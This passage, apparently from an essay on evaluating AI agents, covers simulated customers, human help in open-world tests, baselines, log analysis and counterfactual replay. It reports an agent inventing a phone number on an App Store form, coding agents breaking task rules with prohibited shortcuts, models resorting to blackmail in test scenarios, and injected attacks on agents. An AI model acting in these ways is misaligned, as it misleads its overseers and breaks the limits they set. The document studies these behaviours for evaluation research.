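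To check the simulator, Shi and colleagues fitted it to earlier records and compared its predictions with eight later weeks of real sales at 67 machines. It predicted total sales to within 0.7%. Its predictions for a single machine in a single week were much less accurate, with errors that added up to 47% of sales, although using each machine's recent average as the prediction gave larger errors, at 56%.

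The test didn't cover customers' reactions to prices, which Shi and colleagues set by assumption. This matters because the right price depends heavily on the elasticity. In a simple model where elasticity is constant, the most profitable price is

cost × elasticity / (elasticity − 1)

AutoVend's elasticities range from 2.4 to 3.5, so a snack that costs the shop 10 yuan should sell for between 14 and 17 yuan. If real customers had an elasticity of 1.8, the best price would be 22.5 yuan, and an agent that looked good at pricing in the simulation would charge far too little.

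Fixing the environment helps show where variation comes from. Shi and colleagues ran each model three times in the same simulated world. The standard deviation of the final results was about 11% of the average for the steadiest models and 46% for Kimi K3. The results of a fixed rule for running the machines varied by only 1.1% across three seeds, so most of the variation between the models' runs probably came from their choices rather than from chance differences in demand.

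### Simulated customers are models too

A formula can simulate customers who silently buy drinks, but simulating customers who talk to the agent usually requires a language model, and the choice of model can change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who tested two agents with different simulated customers could mistake a gap of that size for a difference between the agents.

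Seshadri and colleagues also had real people play the customers on 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five simulated runs:

| | Simulated customers | Customers in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderately difficult tasks | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average over all six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

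The averages are fairly close because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Some of the gap at each level may be regression to the mean, because the difficulty levels came from only five runs per task. New simulated runs on the same tasks would show how much of the gap this explains.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used a much larger sample of 451 people, who played the customers on 165 τ-bench tasks. They compared these people with 31 simulators, keeping the agent fixed. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, where real people would complain. This made the tasks easier and raised the agent's success rate. More capable models didn't reliably play the customer more realistically.

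If simulated customers are equally easy on every agent, the agents' ranking may still be right. Simulated customers that favour one agent are a bigger problem. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested this by making a simulated user give more favourable feedback to a chosen agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four existing sets of checks for simulators detected the bias.

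An experimenter can reduce the risk by repeating the comparison with customers simulated by models from several companies. But these models may all be too polite, so the experimenter should also test a sample of the tasks with real people.

### Why Anthropic opened a real shop

Anthropic already had results from Vending-Bench, a simulation, when it opened its office shop. Anthropic says in its account of the first phase that AI models can do more useful work if they can keep going for days or weeks without human help. Andon Labs had built Vending-Bench to test whether models could do so, and the next step was to see "how the simulated research translates to the physical world".

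The shop produced problems that the simulation couldn't, such as a craze for metal cubes, but it wasn't entirely real. The agent's email tool couldn't send messages to the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how an agent copes with real customers than of how it deals with real suppliers.

### An app store ledger

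When the surroundings are real, people inevitably do some of the work. Kapoor and colleagues recorded this unusually carefully when they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw. These are the main entries, taken from the paper and the essay version by Kapoor and colleagues:

| Work | Who did it | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
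| Set up the computer, logging and accounts | Experimenters | About 8 hours and $50 |
| Find and fix faults in two dry runs | Experimenters | Not given separately |
| Build the app, fill in the forms and submit | Agent | 45 minutes, $25 |
| Review the app | Apple | 10 days |
| Check whether Apple had decided | Agent | About $975 |
| Sign in and approve security prompts | Experimenters | Intervention |
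| Approve the app's release | Experimenters | Intervention |
| Restart the scaffold after a crash | Experimenters | Intervention |
| Help the agent when it couldn't find its login details | Experimenters | Avoidable intervention |

Four of the five interventions were due to Apple's rules or the crash. The experimenters count only the fifth, for the lost login details, as the agent's own failure, and they conclude that the agent came very close to automating the whole task.

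That conclusion depends on which entries count as help. For this one app, people spent about ten times as long preparing the agent as the agent spent building and submitting the app. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a spammer would need to do the setup only once. If n is the number of apps and v is the human time each one needs after setup, then

human hours per app = 8 / n + v

Spread over 1,000 apps, the setup takes less than 30 seconds per app. But if approvals and security prompts took a hypothetical ten minutes per app, they would add up to 167 hours. These required steps are a poor measure of the agent's ability, so it is reasonable not to count them as its failures. A forecast of how many apps a spammer could publish should include them, though a spammer might avoid some of that work. The agent itself got past the lost login details by finding a stored key that let it check on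 the app without signing in.

The crash is harder to classify. Kapoor and colleagues call it an infrastructure failure and describe this as a judgement call. That label makes sense if the claim is about the model, because Opus didn't cause the crash. It makes less sense if the claim is about the complete agent, because the experiment then tests the scaffold too, and a firm using the same agent would also have to restart it.

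Counting interventions also rewards an agent for not asking for help. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up. Asking the experimenters for the real number would have been better, but it would have counted as another intervention. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to invent the number.

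Most of the roughly $1,000 total cost came from the experimenters' choice to have the agent check for Apple's decision every 5 minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of every 30. Over ten days that is 2,880 checks, or about 34 cents each. At the default interval and the same price per check, the total would be about $160.

### When help distorts the result

When an experiment tests what an agent can do, people can help it past an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, because that help doesn't supply the ability being tested. Without help, the experiment would show only that the CAPTCHA blocks bots.

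Human help can confound a comparison of models. Suppose one model publishes an app alone, while another gets stuck three times and needs a hint each time. Both apps reach the store, so the outcomes are the same even though the first model did much better. The second model got more help because it was weaker, so the help hides the difference the experimenter wants to measure. Experimenters may also give better hints to the model they expect to succeed.

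Open-world experiments differ widely in how much people help. In five of the ten that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, people helped only with setup. They monitored two others and worked closely with the agent in two more. The tenth compared agents with and without guidance.

### Taking the human away

That tenth experiment is close to an ablation of human help. In *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026), Dimitris Papailiopoulos gave Claude Code and Codex the same difficult task of building a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, that could run programs written in a very simple computer language.

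In the first round, both agents tried to train a network on examples and failed. Codex then moved much of the calculation into ordinary code, which the instructions prohibited. Claude Code set the network's internal values by hand. In the second round, Papailiopoulos guided both agents. Claude Code trained a network that passed more than 99.5% of about 800 tests with programs it had not seen. Codex kept using the prohibited shortcuts and missed the 99% target.

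It looks as though human guidance turned Claude Code's failure into a success, but other things changed between the rounds:

- The goal: the first round allowed hand-set values, and Claude Code's hand-built network eventually passed every test. It failed only at training a network, which became the goal in the second round.
- The amount of help in the first round: Claude Code's first hand-built version broke the rules as well. It built a proper one after Papailiopoulos asked whether the network was a real transformer, so this round wasn't free of human help.
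- The size of the problem: the hand-built network used about 65,000 different values, while the trained one handled only whole numbers from −128 to 127.
- Luck: each agent had only one guided attempt at the task, and a second unguided attempt might also have succeeded.

Guidance probably mattered a great deal. Papailiopoulos suggested breaking numbers into smaller pieces, and considers this perhaps the main reason the training worked. This suggestion was a research idea, unlike restarting a crashed program. The result shows that Claude Code could do the engineering with a researcher's direction, but not whether it could have found that direction itself.

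Papailiopoulos also says that a reviewer should reject any comparison between the two agents "as confounded". Claude Code got 22 messages, some with specific design ideas, while Codex got about 26 that mostly told it to try harder. Codex was also working with numbers up to about 8 million. Papailiopoulos still concludes that direction mattered more than encouragement. That is plausible, but the same objection applies, because only Claude Code got direction and Codex may simply have been worse at the task.

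A factorial design could separate these explanations. The experimenter would write one set of messages containing the design ideas and another, sent equally often, that only encourages the agent. Each agent would then attempt the same problem several times with each set. A third condition with no messages would show whether encouragement has any effect.

### The internet keeps changing

Even without human help, an agent on the open internet may find solutions that earlier experiments left behind. Kapoor and colleagues published the full logs of their app experiment, so an agent that repeats the task can now read how the first one did it.

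Websites can also become harder to use. Pages move, sites limit how often a visitor can send requests, and they may block anything that looks like a bot. If an agent succeeds in March and a newer one fails in December, the newer model may be better but the site's defences may have improved too. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple about automated spam four weeks before they published, so a repeat of their experiment might face stricter reviewers as well as better hints. These changes would affect the result in opposite directions and may not cancel out.

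New questions, such as the unpublished ones Kirgis and colleagues used, solve part of this problem. But each question works only until someone publishes the answer. Later models then need a different question, which may be easier or harder.

Another option is to save the web pages an agent might need and give every model the same copies, with any known solutions removed. This works well for tasks that only require reading. But a saved page can't accept a new order or review an app, and an agent with an unusual idea may look for a page that nobody saved. It would then fail because the recording was incomplete, and the experiment would favour models that search the way the experimenter expected.

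### Rules for helpers and customers

Experimenters can decide before a run what help to offer and how much to charge the agent for it. Project Vend's agent could hire Andon Labs for physical work at an hourly rate, and Andon Labs describes a similar arrangement for its other vending machines, where staff help on request for a fee. These fees reduce the agent's profit, so an agent that needs more help earns less. In Project Vend, though, the agent could ask questions for free, so advice didn't reduce its profit.

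No list of rules will cover every problem, so when something unexpected happens in a comparison of models, someone who doesn't know which model is running could decide whether to help. The experimenter can also report how far each agent got before its first unplanned intervention, a measure that later help can't change.

Scripts can similarly standardize the people agents deal with. An actor could offer every agent $100 for a $15 pack of drinks, in exactly the same words. Once the agents give different answers, the actor has to improvise and the comparison becomes less exact. Longer dealings call for real customers, who can each deal with different agents in a random order. This keeps any one agent from getting all the generous customers, but customers still remember what worked on the previous agent.

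### Doing nothing, or following a rule

Some of an agent's result might have happened without the agent. A do-nothing condition measures this by leaving the environment alone. A simple-rule condition shows what an operator could achieve without a language model. In AutoVend, the simple rule sets stock targets from the last 30 days of sales, restocks weekly and adjusts prices through small trials.

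The table gives the final assets Shi and colleagues report, in thousands of yuan. The do-nothing figure is the starting 40,000 yuan minus 180 days of rent for 20 machines, at 4 yuan per machine per day.

| Operator | Final assets | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | +284 | +98 |
| Simple rule | 211 | +185 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | +123 | −63 |
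| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | +108 | −77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | +77 | −108 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | +66 | −119 |
| Do nothing | 26 | 0 | −185 |

Every model made money and did much better than an empty machine, but four of the five would have earned more by following the rule. Without that baseline, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would appear to have run a successful business, since it more than doubled its starting money.

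The simulation may favor the rule, because simulated demand follows regular statistical patterns that suit a formula based on recent sales. A rule like this couldn't handle an employee's request for Dutch chocolate milk. The rule's lead over the four models might therefore shrink or disappear in a real office.

In the real world, a baseline is most useful if it runs at the same time as the agent. For the AI Village's fundraiser, the organisers could have randomly shown visitors either the agents' donation page or one that no agent promoted. They could then have used gifts through the unpromoted page to estimate what the audience would have given anyway, though some visitors to it might already have seen the agents' promotion elsewhere.

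A simple baseline for the app experiment could be a script that submits a ready-made app with standard answers on every form. If Apple accepted it, the agent's success would be weaker evidence that publishing an app takes much intelligence. But the script would have to go through Apple's review, which would take up reviewers' time. Kapoor and colleagues stopped both dry runs before submission to avoid this.

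## Inferring causes from logs and replays

An experimenter who can't repeat a run can still study its log, which usually records everything the agent read, wrote and did. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that a pass-or-fail result can hide problems, such as a scaffold that limits the agent's performance. In the app experiment, Kapoor and colleagues discovered the made-up phone number only when they reviewed the log afterwards.

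The log proves that the agent made up the number, but it can't show whether a different model would have asked for the real one, or whether this model would have asked without the instruction to avoid requests for help. Likewise, the logs of the shadow evaluations show agents drawing conclusions from a few small experiments, but not whether another model would have run more. To answer such questions, researchers either judge from the log or repeat part of the run with something changed.

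### Naming the step that went wrong

In automated failure attribution, an AI model reads the log of a failed run and names the cause. Much of the research uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People labelled each run with the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the original study, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and about 14% for naming the step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites the 14% figure as a reason not to rely on a model's judgement of what caused a failure.

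In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) correctly identified the agent responsible for a failure in 72.3% of runs and the step responsible in 50.0%. Because judges tend to do worse on longer logs, the researchers trained a filter on successful runs to pick out the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run. The judge reads only those steps and their immediate neighbours. With the same underlying model, plain prompting found the right step in 31.5% of runs, an existing attribution procedure raised this to 41.9%, and adding the filter raised it to 50.0%.

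Finding the right step in long runs is still difficult. The filtered judge found it in 59% of the generally shorter runs but only 31% of the longer, more complex ones. Another method, *FALAT* (2026), found the exact step in at most 29% of those harder runs. It came within five steps in up to 53%, which may be close enough for an engineer who plans to read that part of the log.

### What the labels measure

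A judge can also score well without working out what went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried a rule that always picks the last step as the source of the failure, whatever the log contains. It was right 67% to 96% of the time on the sets of failed runs they tested, although several published methods clearly beat such rules on other sets.

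Naagarajan and Streif also checked 596 failed customer-service runs for an action that made success impossible, and found one in only 66. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task, and the convention was to label the point where it gave up. A shop agent that never restocks the fridge has no decisive step either, because it could have placed the order on any day.

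*Who&When Pro* creates failures with known causes, so nobody has to infer them. It replays the start of a successful run exactly, injects one error and lets the run continue, which produced 12,326 failures. But injected errors can be easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a simple word-based classifier that looks at each step separately. In runs from one of the benchmark's agents, it found the error every time, while GPT-4.1 read the whole run and found it 58.8% of the time. In one of those runs, the error was a claim that a book was ready to be placed when the agent hadn't found it yet. Checking that claim requires reading the earlier steps, which the classifier didn't take into account, so it must have relied on wording.

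Counting labels over many logs can mislead too. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) looked at 9,199 runs in which an attack on an agent had succeeded. In 84.9% of them, the harmful text had reached the agent in a response from an outside service. That doesn't show that this route is especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the tasks used it.

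### Replaying a decision

A counterfactual replay produces some of the missing evidence by running the alternative:

1. Restore everything to how it was just before the decision, including the conversation, the agent's notes and the shop's database.
2. Change one component, such as the model, a tool or a message.
3. Let the agent carry on from there several times, because its choices are partly random.
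4. Do the same with nothing changed, and compare the outcomes.

In an invented case, a customer tells the snack kiosk's agent that the building's manager gets 90% off. The customer isn't the manager. The agent enters the discount in its pricing tool, which accepts any price, and sells drinks that cost the kiosk $400 for $40. The firm restores the state just before the message arrived and runs four versions 20 times each:

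| Change | Replays with the ruinous sale |
|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 |
| Newer model | 2 of 20 |
| Pricing tool that rejects prices below cost | 0 of 20 |
| Customer asks for 90% off without the false claim | 3 of 20 |

All three changes help a lot. The results for the model and the message are too close to rank, since 2 out of 20 and 3 out of 20 could easily come from the same underlying rate.

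The unchanged replays show that the original sale was not a chance result. If only 2 of them had ended in the ruinous sale, the loss would have been mostly bad luck, and the newer model's 2 out of 20 would be no improvement.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call the unchanged replay a placebo. They had 13 models read failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office and propose one replacement action for each. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at a random step with the agent's original action, 27.7% succeeded. Without a placebo, even a useless diagnosis would therefore have been given some credit.

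One of those runs failed because of a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Seven models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five replays, compared with one in five with the original. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent's success rate fell from three in five to zero.

A model can also locate a mistake without knowing how to fix it. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about where runs had gone wrong, but it came eighth at repairing them. The repair ranking is uncertain because no difference between models' repair scores was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

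Canale and Soulis used only failures that the agent tended to repeat on fresh attempts. During a month in a real shop, an agent may also make one-off mistakes, which replays would mostly show to be bad luck.

Even a clear replay result covers only what follows from one decision. The newer model would probably have handled this customer better, but the firm doesn't know how much the kiosk would have earned in April, because it might have had different stock, customers and problems if that model had been in charge from the start.

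### Errors in the replay

An incomplete copy of a state can give wrong results without warning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, then continued each with a fixed script instead of an AI model. The copies passed an identity check, but their continuations differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the software hadn't saved its position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail.

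The copies agreed, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed the fault. Saving the position fixed the fault. The final outcomes matched in every case, so the fault might not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the run succeeded. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test its effect on an AI model's behaviour, though. They recommend comparing an unchanged replay with the original run before drawing conclusions. An exact match may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers, because the same input can produce different answers. The experimenter then has to compare how often each outcome occurs.

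Replaying a run from an early step also makes the agent redo every later step. The kiosk agent avoided the ruinous sale in 2 of the 20 unchanged replays. If the firm restarted the run from that morning's stock check, the agent would also avoid the sale about 10% of the time, even though the stock check didn't contribute to the sale. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a fresh decision still makes a statistically significant difference. For the kiosk agent, this would be the decision to grant the discount, because replays that start after the sale can't prevent it.

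### When blame exceeds 100%

The firm now tests the newer model and the stricter pricing tool together, and the ruinous sale never happens. Treating the replay results as exact, its chance under each combination is:

| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 0% |
| New model | 10% | 0% |

Changing the model alone lowers the chance by 80 points, and changing the tool alone lowers it by 90. These add up to 170 points, but the total reduction is only 90, so the model and the tool together are assigned 189% of the blame. The sum exceeds 100% because either change alone would usually have been enough.

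Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the total by making the changes in every possible order and averaging what each one adds:

| Order of changes | Model's share | Tool's share |
|---|---|---|
| Model, then tool | 80 | 10 |
| Tool, then model | 0 | 90 |
| Average | 40 | 50 |

The shares now add up to 90. Shah tested the method on an artificial system that fails only if two steps both go wrong, so correcting either one prevents the failure. The method gave the two steps nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step almost nothing.

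Shapley values divide credit but don't predict what a change would do. The model's share is 40 points, but replacing the model alone would lower the chance of the sale by 80 points. The shares also depend on which changes the experimenter includes. If changing any one of the model, the tool or the customer's message would have prevented the loss, each would get a third of the blame. Leaving the message out of the analysis would raise the model's share to a half, even though the model is the same. A firm deciding what to fix should therefore look at the replay results themselves.

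### Customers can't start again

The firm can restore the kiosk's files, notes and conversations, but not its customers' memories or the drinks they have taken away. Tools that affect the outside world are also a problem, because an agent replayed with a working email account would email the suppliers again. Shah's demonstrations avoid this by using imitation tools.

A replay of a real conversation is reliable until someone outside the software has to respond. The log contains everything the firm needs to test whether the newer model would grant the 90% discount. But if that model offers 10% instead, the log can't show whether the customer would have accepted, argued or left. A simulated customer could supply the reply, but would probably be more cooperative than a real one.

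Replaying single replies could still help with Project Vend, where the model and the instructions changed together. Anthropic could give customer messages from the first phase to the old and new models, each with the old and new instructions. The offer of $100 for a $15 six-pack would be a good test, because the customer had already named a price. Comparing the replies would show how much the model and the instructions each changed them, but not how much each changed the shop's profit.

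### Reasons the agent gives

Agents often write down their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not be what caused the action. Even if the kiosk agent wrote "The manager is entitled to this discount" just before the sale, it might have granted the discount anyway and written the sentence only as a justification.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning and letting the model continue. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a thought that contradicts it. If the answer stays the same, the original thought may not have affected it. *RFEval* (2026) uses a similar test and also requires the reasoning and the answer to be consistent.

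In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) have the model itself generate new text many times from a chosen point. They applied this method to test scenarios in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail someone, although a person reading a single log could easily have taken self-preservation for the motive.

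They also found that text from outside the model had small and unstable effects compared with text the model generated itself. If an answer stays the same after researchers insert a contradictory thought, this may therefore show only that the unnatural edit had little effect on the model. Deleting a sentence has a different weakness, because the model may express the same idea again a line later. Macar and colleagues measure this by counting how many new versions it takes to get rid of the idea.

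An agent's stated reason is still useful as a hypothesis. If the kiosk agent mentions the manager's discount, the firm can test that reason by replaying the run without the false claim. The fall from 18 ruinous sales to 3 is much better evidence than the agent's explanation, because it shows what happens when the supposed cause is absent.

### Tracing profit to actions

A business agent makes thousands of decisions, and its final profit shows little about which ones mattered, as Shi and colleagues note in their vending study. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) try to connect decisions to profit in a simulated shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses abroad. Their software traces each gain or loss back through the shop's records to the actions that led to it.

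For example, two models faced the same rise in tariffs. Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new tariff, included it in its prices and paused sales to the United States until it had better terms. The order linked to these actions earned $2,136.48. MiniMax M2.5 left tariffs and shipping out of its minimum price, and the order linked to this omission lost $34.15.

This bookkeeping is careful, but it records the $2,136.48 profit on an order, not how much checking the tariff changed that profit. If Gemini would have earned $1,900 on the order without checking, the check added about $236. The method also has trouble with missed opportunities, because an order the agent never received has no profit or loss to trace.

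Two other parts of Business Arena come closer to measuring effects. In one ablation, Pan and colleagues changed only how a seller dealt with tariffs, keeping the market and the rest of its strategy the same. Taking tariffs into account when choosing markets raised final net worth by an average of $25,900, compared with not actively choosing markets. This ablation compares whole runs, but it measures the value of a strategy, not of Gemini's particular decision.

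The simulator can also save the agent's context, its files and the entire market at any moment, then continue from there with a different model or action. Pan and colleagues could rerun Gemini's shop from just before Gemini looked up the tariff, with and without the new information, and compare the final profits. They could also put MiniMax in charge from that point to see how much of the difference between the two orders came from the model and how much from the state of the shop by then.
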